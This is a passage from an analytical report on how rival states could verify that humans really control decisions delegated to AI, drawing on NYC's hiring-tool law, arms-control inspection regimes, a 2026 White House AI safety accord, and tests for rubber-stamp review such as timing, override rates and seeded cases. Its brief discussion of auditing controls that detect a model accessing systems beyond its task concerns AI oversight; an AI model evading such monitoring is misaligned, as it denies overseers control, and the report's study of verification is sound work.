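On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that found DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The results differed because DCWP had not followed its own enforcement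 workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Parties to a delegation agreement would need to settle in advance how inspectors should read a declaration, because otherwise each side could interpret it to reach the finding it wanted.

Timko and Schmidt also give the figures of 32 companies and 17 potential violations in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They add that the 32 came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies known to have published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only employers who had already accepted that the law applied to them, and provide no evidence about the majority, who had published no audit.

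That left complaints as the main way to find anyone else. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that DCWP had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools. Better telephone routing would solve only part of the problem. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which rejected applicants can seldom know unless the employer has disclosed it, so the process works worst against employers who hide their use of these tools.

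DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because there would be hardly any even if non-compliance were common. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which can show how a recruiter uses a score. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violators beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

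Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The staff suggested that DCWP start investigations from federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that name vendors or users of such tools.

### What the city changed in 2026

New York has strengthened DCWP, the enforcing agency, but has not changed the coverage test. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a more aggressive DCWP under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A bill reported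 by Hoodline in May would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, with an online complaints portal.

Other measures do not change the definition. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, includes no new rules for hiring tools, so employers will continue to decide for themselves whether the law on hiring tools covers them.

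The city has a similar problem with its own departments. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), which covers a separate state audit, notes that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more AI or reporting it more fully, and it is impossible to tell which from a self-reported list alone.

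### Lessons for an agreement between rivals

These results come from a city regulating employers, so they may not fully apply to states or competing AI companies. A rival has stronger reasons to hide violations than an employer facing a modest fine, and stronger reasons to look for them than an overstretched city department. In an agreement between rivals, self-classification would probably cause more trouble than it did in the city, and neglect by the enforcer would probably cause less.

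The inspected party should not decide what the agreement covers. Under New York City's Local Law 144, coverage depends on how much the software influences a hiring or promotion decision, which the employer knows best and has the most reason to understate. An agreement could instead list the decisions it covers. If it covers "every refusal of housing benefit", a refusal belongs in the declaration whether a model, a spreadsheet or a caseworker alone produced it. The agency must still report what AI was involved, but its answer does not affect whether the refusal is covered. A joint commission could settle borderline cases.

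Existing laws differ in how much AI involvement they require before they apply. According to Cunningham and Witt, an Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for certain employment purposes, though the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so someone must judge how much the tool influenced it. Under the Illinois approach, employers cannot avoid the requirement by claiming that AI had little influence, but they face more paperwork because ordinary office software now contains AI features. An agreement can limit this paperwork by naming only a few important classes of decision.

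Parties should also have to make negative declarations, which are signed statements that no AI output reaches a particular desk or class of decision. In New York, an employer with no covered tool and an employer hiding one both publish nothing. If every employer had been required to file either an audit or a signed statement that it used no automated tool, the 373 that published nothing would have had to disclose their tools, make a claim that someone could disprove, or openly fail to file. A negative declaration doesn't prove that no AI is used, and a determined cheat will sign a false one. But a single invoice, login record or former employee can then show that it is false, without any argument about how much the software influenced anyone.

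Thresholds for declaring decisions should rest on facts that two hostile inspectors would count in the same way. They should be able to agree on whether a model produced an output before a caseworker decided, how many of the month's decisions had such an output, and how many people had permission to enter a different result. They could argue indefinitely about whether the output "substantially assisted" the caseworker. The countable facts determine which decisions a party must declare and open to inspection. They don't establish real human control, so inspectors then have to find out whether the human review was real.

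### Redesign just below the line

The main objection to countable thresholds is that a cheat can see exactly how far it can go without crossing them. Lawyers looked for the limits of New York's definition as soon as it appeared. In April 2023, the month DCWP published its final rule, Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) noted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that employers apparently needed no bias audit if they used a tool's output in a way other than the three listed. Wright and colleagues observe that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for the 0.8 ratio, although Local Law 144 does not require it.

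A delegation agreement would encourage the same behaviour. If it applied to any desk that made more than 1,000 AI-assisted decisions a month, an agency could split one desk of 4,500 into five desks of 900. If it counted only scores and recommendations, a supplier could replace the score with a paragraph that made the intended decision obvious. If it counted outputs that appeared before the human decided, the agency could have caseworkers enter a quick provisional decision, then let them revise it after seeing the model's answer. That last change might even be an improvement if the caseworkers took the provisional decision seriously.

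A vaguer standard would let inspectors object to all three tricks, since they could judge an arrangement by what it does rather than what it is called. But this requires an inspector or court with the authority to overrule the party's own reading, and rival states seldom accept one. Without such an authority, vagueness favours the party that interprets the rule. New York's employers did not need to redesign anything if they could conclude that the score was not their most important criterion, and reaching that conclusion left no trace.

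Reorganising work to stay under a numerical limit is easier to detect. If the limit applies at 1,000 decisions a month, five desks making 900 each stand out in a declaration, especially if one desk made 4,500 the year before. The parties can make this evasion harder by counting decisions across a whole organisation and by requiring declarations well below the limit, say at 200 decisions a month. They would also have to revise the definitions regularly as products change. A party could still keep its AI use below the declaration level or hide it entirely, so the choice of numbers matters less for decisions that are few but grave. The threshold for declaring should be one decision when AI is used to release a weapon.

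## Who inspects companies, agencies and armed forces, and with what access

A declaration helps a rival only if someone other than its author can check it. The parties could give this job to each other's officials, an international body, a domestic regulator or a private audit firm. The choice largely determines what the inspector may see, because an organisation will show its own country's regulator files it would not show a foreign official.

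### Four kinds of inspector

A rival state's officials have the strongest motive to inspect thoroughly, and their government will believe what they report. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, relied on such officials to check compliance with the START treaties, which cut their nuclear arsenals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes routine visits, short-notice visits to suspect sites and, under the first treaty, inspectors stationed around the clock at certain facilities. These resident inspectors checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty.

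Either side could end the inspections by refusing entry. They stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia would not reschedule them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the last of the treaties. The United States then revoked the Russian inspectors' visas. A joint commission handled disputes, but it decided by consensus and so could not overrule either government. Rival officials are also the people a party most wants to keep its secrets from.

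Inspection by an international body seems less hostile than inspection by another state, and small states that could not field their own inspectors can use its findings. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes are not making weapons. Its board of 35 countries, 13 of them chosen for their nuclear capability, can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The agency itself cannot impose penalties, and any permanent member of the Council can veto them. Its inspectors can also miss undeclared work. As Wasil and colleagues recount, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed the violations afterwards.

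A domestic regulator can use the law to demand files, and the secrets in them stay in the country. Companies that would turn away a foreign inspector do admit their own government. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But a rival has to trust officials whom the other government appoints and pays. Wasil and colleagues mention proposals for an international institution that would certify national regulators. It could review a regulator's methods and accompany a few of its visits without reading every file. That might reassure a rival about banks or AI companies, but it would be less reassuring about a ministry or an army, because the regulator would be inspecting its own government.

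A private auditor can start quickly, work in several countries and promise confidentiality by contract. But the inspected company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the job to a lenient one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor's commentary, calls for rules partly to protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't.

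### The auditors in the White House accord

AI companies are about to try private auditing on a large scale. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published a voluntary accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later accounts list under its parent, SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no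 deadline for finishing their work.

Auditors will examine the safeguards around the models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and to keep the models from hacking into other systems. An auditor might therefore test whether an alarm goes off when a model tries to access a system outside its task. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the controls are to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined.

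None of these published commitments requires an auditor to determine whether people or AI systems choose the company's research projects, approve its releases or change its safety settings. The closest is a promise to give oversight staff enough authority to do their job, which an auditor could use as a basis for some checks. If a company lists "an engineer reviews every alert" among its controls, an auditor testing that control has to test the engineer's review. But the company writes the list and can leave that control out.

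Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord's signatories never settled who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules for them, but her criticism is specific and easy to check against the accord. A firm could judge controls that it helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers might still read a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Someone could similarly mistake a favourable report on a company's models for evidence that people run the company.

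Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Three settings

Companies are the easiest of the three to inspect because they already let outsiders examine their accounts. Financial auditors pick some payments and ask for evidence that the right person approved them. They could do the same for loans or software releases. The US audit regulator warned auditors in 2013 that a signature on a review is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review works. Companies would still worry about trade secrets, and foreign governments would worry about whether the auditor is honest. Two governments could each list the audit firms they trust and require companies to hire one on both lists.

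Government agencies answer to courts, legislatures and audit offices. A court can order a benefits agency to explain why it stopped one tenant's payments, but only if the tenant appeals. A legislative committee can question the minister. An audit office can examine records across a whole agency, as New York's State Comptroller did when his staff rechecked the city's work on hiring software. Foreign governments see only what these bodies publish.

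Domestic inspectors are enough for many agency decisions. If AI takes over housing claims, the people who lose out are the country's own citizens, and they need a report that their legislature can act on. But rival states have a direct interest in who makes decisions about export licences, sanctions and border control. An agreement covering those decisions would need foreign or international inspectors, and few agencies are used to admitting them.

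Armed forces face the sharpest conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets. Wan, Tefera and colleagues open *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* with a Tomahawk missile strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Citing a Military Times investigation, Wan and colleagues say the likely cause was old data in Maven, an AI targeting platform, which still listed the school as a military compound. They add that the people deferring to the system did not know the listing was wrong.

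To judge whether anyone had real control over that strike, an inspector would need the target file, the date of its last update, the images on the operators' screens and how long the operators had to decide. An enemy would learn from the same records how the United States finds its targets and how quickly it attacks them. American investigators or a defence committee of Congress could plausibly see all of it, but the United States would not show it to Iran or China.

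A workable arrangement might give a domestic body the full files and let the rival examine that body's methods. This is much weaker than inspection, because the rival would be relying on an institution that answers to the other side.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors have faced this conflict between access and secrecy before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, have to look inside factories and military sites that hold many legitimate secrets.

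Inspectors mostly make routine visits. Member states declare their relevant plants and any weapons stocks, and inspectors visit those sites to check the declarations. They also watch the destruction of declared weapons. Routine visits can expose false entries in a declaration, but they don't cover sites that a state has left out.

Any member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, and the OPCW's team may arrive in the country as little as 12 hours after the government receives notice. Wasil and colleagues stress that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request. The accused state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and in the meantime they can watch the exits for vehicles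 carrying evidence away.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host hide what is irrelevant to the accusation. Under the Convention's verification annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of a sample to whether a listed chemical is present, to keep a company's formula secret. It may also limit the number of buildings inspectors can enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show its innocence by other means. If it covers a reactor, for instance, it might let inspectors test the waste pipe.

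No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although members have suspected violations and the United States has publicly accused several members of them. Members have preferred consultations and, in Syria, fact-finding missions to investigate alleged attacks. A state that requests a challenge inspection risks looking reckless if the inspectors find nothing, and it may have revealed what its intelligence services know. The accused state can also request a challenge inspection in return.

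The unused right to request a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, though nobody can measure how much. But each year without a request makes the first one more politically charged. New START avoided this problem by allowing each side up to 18 inspections a year, which it could carry out without accusing the other of cheating. A delegation agreement would do better to adopt a similar quota and reserve challenge inspections for sites the quota doesn't cover.

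### Inspecting a habit of work

A chemical inspector can tolerate a 108-hour delay because a nerve agent leaves traces on pipes and soil that a hurried clean-up may miss. The same delay would ruin an inspection of human control, because an office where review is only nominal can start reviewing properly as soon as inspectors reach the front desk and stop after they leave. Watching the exits would not help either, since the office doesn't need to remove anything.

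Managed access also needs redesigning. In a factory, the host can switch off a computer screen because it is usually irrelevant to the inspection. In a targeting office or a benefits agency, the review happens on the screen, so the host could mask the content and leave the actions visible. With the images and map blurred, an inspector sitting behind a military reviewer might see that she opened four images, asked a colleague a question and rejected the proposal. The inspector would still learn how long she took, which is a military secret. An international inspector could keep the times confidential and report only whether they met an agreed minimum, although the minimum would give a rival a rough idea of how fast the reviewers work.

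Two features of the Convention would also work well for agreements on AI delegation. Inspectors could choose on the day which desks, shifts and classes of decision to examine, just as they choose which buildings to enter under the Convention. The host would also have to offer other evidence for whatever it conceals, which matters even more in an office, where so much would be concealed. For example, an air force that masks a target's location could let inspectors ask the reviewer what would have made her refuse.

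Inspectors can also detect an office that reviews claims carefully only during visits, because careful review takes longer. Suppose an agency's declaration implies that each caseworker decides 60 claims a day. During an inspection, the caseworkers phone applicants and check payslips, and each claim takes 25 minutes, or about 19 claims in an eight-hour day. Either the office is building up a large backlog or it does not normally work this way. Inspectors can then ask to see the backlog and the office's output for the weeks before and after the visit. The agency could pass this check by hiring enough people to review every claim properly, which would bring it into compliance.

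Inspectors could live near the sites they monitor, as they did at missile plants under the first START treaty. People work differently when someone is watching, so a resident inspector in a claims office cannot be sure that she sees its usual habits. This matters less if she is there every day, because staff then work carefully as a matter of routine. Continuous monitoring is expensive, which Wasil and colleagues think may be one reason New START dropped it. It would suit a few command posts better than hundreds of benefit offices. It also would not catch AI advice that reviewers receive before they get to their desks.

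### How much inspection states have accepted

States have often done without any of this. For the Uppsala study, Wan and colleagues took 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted them into four levels of oversight:

- verified compliance, in which an independent body has access and can confirm what states report
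- demonstrated compliance, in which states report on themselves and nobody checks
- consultation, in which states can raise concerns but have no binding procedure
- no oversight at all

The last group was the largest, with about 50 agreements (nearly 40%). There were 17 new verified agreements in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of two from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

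The figures are a rough guide. They come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and counting agreements gives a forgotten nineteenth-century pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The top category also includes New START, which does not strictly fit the definition because its inspectors were the two rivals' own officials. A heading in the study gives the result as 40% of all regulated *weapons*, which a count of agreements does not support.

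The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI has no published means of checking it, which is quite ordinary by this standard. The count covers only signed agreements and leaves out those that failed because the parties could not agree on inspectors, so it does not show that states would refuse inspection of delegated decisions. It also does not show how many of the 50 would have been worth inspecting.

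Wan and colleagues argue that rivals agree to strong inspection only when they have a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Delegation of military authority to AI may come to meet both conditions, since satellites reveal little about it. Better verification methods can also make governments more willing to accept inspection. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

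For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states go ahead without the great powers, as a group of states did in the cluster munitions talks that began in 2007. Those states set a two-year deadline and allowed voting so that no single country could block the result. The agreement was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on delegation to AI made this way might set a norm and give inspectors practice, but they would at first be inspecting the armed forces that worry rivals least.

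The great powers could instead sign a limit without inspections, as they did with biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposal to verify that ban, partly to protect proprietary information. The Soviet Union had joined the ban but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

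## Testing whether human review is real or nominal

Inspectors inside an office have to find out whether the people who approve decisions also examine them. In September 2026 witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Many American laws and bills still require little more than approval. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, found a jumble of terms in them, including "involvement", "oversight", "review" and "meaningful review". Under some bills a company need not disclose that it used AI if a person reviewed the result, so a cursory glance can be enough to exempt it.

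No single test covers everything that real human control requires, so inspectors need several.

### Time per decision

The simplest test, which inspectors can do from the declaration alone, is to divide the reviewers' total working time by the number of decisions they approve. Ten reviewers who each work seven hours a day have 10 × 7 × 3,600 = 252,000 seconds between them. If they approve 50,000 decisions a day, they have about five seconds for each, even with no breaks or meetings. To spend ten minutes on each decision, the office would need about 1,190 reviewers.

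Concentrating review on difficult cases can break a delegation limit that covers every decision, even though it may be a sensible way to run an office. If reviewers spend seven minutes on each of 500 difficult cases, they use 210,000 of their 252,000 seconds, leaving less than a second for each of the other 49,500. The AI has in effect decided 99% of the cases, and it may also have picked the 500. Inspectors should therefore ask for the time spent on each decision as well as the average, although ample time doesn't prove that anyone examined the case.

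The best-documented example of too little time spent on review comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, saw internal records of Cigna's PxDx system, which flags tests and treatments that don't match a list of approved diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Even working day and night for all 59 days, that doctor would have had only 42 seconds per claim. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

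Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its formal answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1.2-second figure. It described PxDx as a process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* (Hilton) quotes the company as saying that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

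The lawsuit depends on whether doctors who use an automated system are themselves making the decisions, a question that any limit on delegation would raise. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide because they used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The judge held that the plans' plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

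At that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so his order interprets the promise but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial is due to start on 30 November 2027. That is more than four years after the suit began, and parties to an arms agreement would need an answer much sooner.

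### How often reviewers overrule the AI

A low override rate means little until inspectors know how often the AI is wrong. If it makes 50,000 decisions a day and five are mistakes, a perfect reviewer will overrule it only five times a day.

A higher override rate is easy to fake. Suppose the AI gets 1% of the 50,000 daily decisions wrong, or 500 a day. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes overrule the AI 400 times. Nominal reviewers who know that inspectors count overrides can reject 400 cases at random and report the same rate, but only about four of those rejections will correct a mistake. Inspectors can expose this by having independent experts decide a sample of the overruled cases again. The experts should also do this for a sample of the approvals, to estimate the AI's error rate.

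Appeals offer a rougher estimate. A congressional committee chair, quoted in a later ProPublica report, noted that patients on one type of Cigna plan appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so other reviewers reversed about 16% of all the refusals. The refusals that went unappealed may have been sounder, if the patients with the strongest cases were the ones who appealed. These figures come from a different process from PxDx, for which Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so an inspector who relied on PxDx appeals would learn nothing about the other 95% of cases.

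### What an override costs the reviewer

Some reviewers notice a mistake and approve it anyway because correcting it would take too long or hurt their pay or career. Suppose a caseworker has a target of 200 cases in a seven-hour day, or 126 seconds each. If approving takes one click and overruling takes a 12-minute form, every override uses the time allotted to nearly six cases. Inspectors can time both actions on the office's own software. They can also read the bonus rules and compare the careers of staff who often overrule the AI with those of staff who rarely do.

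Speed targets deserve particular attention. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Khan describes a California bill that would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version of the bill also banned performance measures that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations.

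Blame can discourage staff from overruling the AI even where no rule does. If managers reprimand a caseworker who wrongly overrules the AI but excuse one who wrongly follows it, staff will learn to follow it. This difference in treatment rarely appears in a written policy, so inspectors would have to ask staff in private what happened to the last person who wrongly overruled the system.

### What the reviewer could see

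A reviewer who has time and freedom still needs facts that could contradict the AI. Inspectors can check whether those facts were on the screen and whether the reviewer opened them. The dispute over Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, shows why both checks matter.

Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham in 2024. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known militants, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people. Abraham's investigation, excerpted in Longreads (2024), states that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* adds that officers spent about 20 seconds on each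 target, although they knew that roughly 10% of the identifications were wrong. Many checked only that the target was a man. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (*'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, Magzter's copy of the Guardian's report).

The military rejects this account. IDF (2024), a statement that the Israel Defense Forces last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Under the rules it describes, being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, which the IDF published, the military said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations".

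Outsiders have not been able to settle the matter. Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' testimony. RUSI, a British defence think tank, thought it more likely that software sorted the intelligence and people created the targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree, since a machine does the initial screening in both, but differ on what happened next. The military mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be true if the officers ignored the rules.

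The time test might have missed the problem. An officer who checks 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each needs only 20 minutes, so a declaration could show more than enough working time to review every target. A log of the files each analyst opened would be much better evidence. If analysts approved thousands of targets without opening the underlying intelligence, they cannot have examined it independently.

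Even a reviewer who opens everything may be unable to catch an error if the file is wrong, as it apparently was for the school struck in Minab. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says reviewers would have had to compare recent satellite photographs with older ones to notice the mistake. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. Whether AI contributed to the error is still disputed, but an hour studying the target file would probably not have revealed a school. Inspectors should therefore sample decisions, find out what the organisation knew at the time, and compare this with what the reviewer was shown.

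In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) finds that displays which explain an AI's reasoning can help, but also make the operator's job more complicated and can weaken control. She also warns that people may trust a machine too much or too little. Inspectors should watch trained staff use the display on real cases.

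### Evidence of review in the Amsterdam cases

European courts have had to judge similar claims about human review because the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company can avoid that rule by showing that a person took part in the decision.

In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had made the decisions to close the accounts of drivers whom the company accused of fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 and found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to the EU agency Eurofound. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. Uber also failed to show what its reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge fraud. The court therefore found that the decisions were solely automated,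 as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains.

Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had won a similar point in 2021. Their lawyer called it the first ruling he knew of in which a court found that workers were subject to automated decisions (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The appeal court decided Ola's case on the same day as two cases against Uber. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the companies' algorithms worked. In Uber's case, the court refused to let trade secrecy block information needed to explain the decisions.

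An agreement between rivals could copy the appeal court's approach to evidence. A party that claims human review would have to prove it with more than a list of reviewers' names.

The lack of contact with the drivers also suggests a test. Inspectors can look in each file for evidence that the reviewer obtained independently of the AI, such as a note of a phone call to the tenant or a payslip from the employer. Khan describes a California bill that would require managers to gather independent evidence about a worker before acting on an algorithm's recommendation. An office could fake a note of a phone call, but inspectors can check a few calls with the people who supposedly received them.

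### Explaining past decisions

Inspectors can pick a decision from that morning, hand the reviewer the file without the AI's output, and ask why she decided as she did. Someone who examined the case should be able to point to the important facts and say what would have changed her mind. Asking on the same day is fairer, because even a careful reviewer will forget most of last month's cases.

A written reason is much weaker evidence, partly because an AI can write one and partly because people also give poor reasons. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one patient's vitamin D test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, a requirement that would rule out coverage for anyone's first test. The test had found a deficiency, and an outside reviewer later ruled the test necessary.

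People can also sincerely explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for their reasons. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Inspectors could similarly show a reviewer ten of her recent decisions with two of the outcomes reversed. If she defends the reversed outcomes as readily as the others, she is probably producing reasons for whatever outcome she is shown, although she may also have forgotten the cases.

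### Working with the AI switched off

Inspectors can test whether staff could decide without the AI by switching it off for a day or hiding its output for a random set of cases. If nobody can handle a claim without it, the office has no real power to decide against the AI. Slower work without the AI is much weaker evidence, because good tools also make honest reviewers faster.

Hiding the AI's recommendation in some cases shows how often caseworkers would disagree with it on their own. Suppose they decide 200 claims without seeing the recommendation and reach a different result in 24 of them, or 12%. When they can see it, they overrule it in only 0.2% of cases. They may have good reasons to be persuaded by it, so independent experts should examine the 24 disagreements. If the AI was wrong in 15 of them, the caseworkers can recognise mistakes that they normally approve.

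Human reviewers can lose skills while keeping the formal power to decide. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that spots growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. A single test with the AI switched off at the start of an agreement would miss such a decline, so inspectors would need to repeat it.

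### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. It affects people who are trying to do their job well, which makes it hard to distinguish clearly between real and nominal review.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced got 46%. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, written cases to diagnose with the help of a language model.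 Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, against about 85% for those who received only correct advice.

Both were short experiments in which mistakes could not harm patients. Doctors might take more care in a clinic, or less care after a thousand correct suggestions in a row. Still, the results suggest that training and good intentions will not remove the bias. An agreement that requires independent judgement could make reviewers record a provisional view before they see the AI's answer. Inspectors could then count how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the answer, and check whether the changes were improvements.

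### Seeded cases

Inspectors can measure a reviewer's attention directly by slipping seeded cases, which contain a known error, into the reviewer's normal work. Airports already do this with software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software shows that the threat was false, and otherwise it reports the miss. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener, and the screeners get practice at spotting threats they would otherwise almost never see.

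In an office, the inspector might add invented benefit claims with an AI recommendation that the file plainly contradicts. Suppose she plants 20 errors. A careful reviewer catches each with a probability of 80%, and a rubber stamp catches each with a probability of 5%, so on average they catch 16 and 1. Let the pass mark be 10. If the catches are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ<sub>k=10</sub><sup>20</sup> C(20, k) × *p*<sup>k</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>20−k</sup>,

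where *p* is the chance of catching one error and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 20. The careful reviewer passes 99.9% of the time. The rubber stamp passes about once in 90 million tests.

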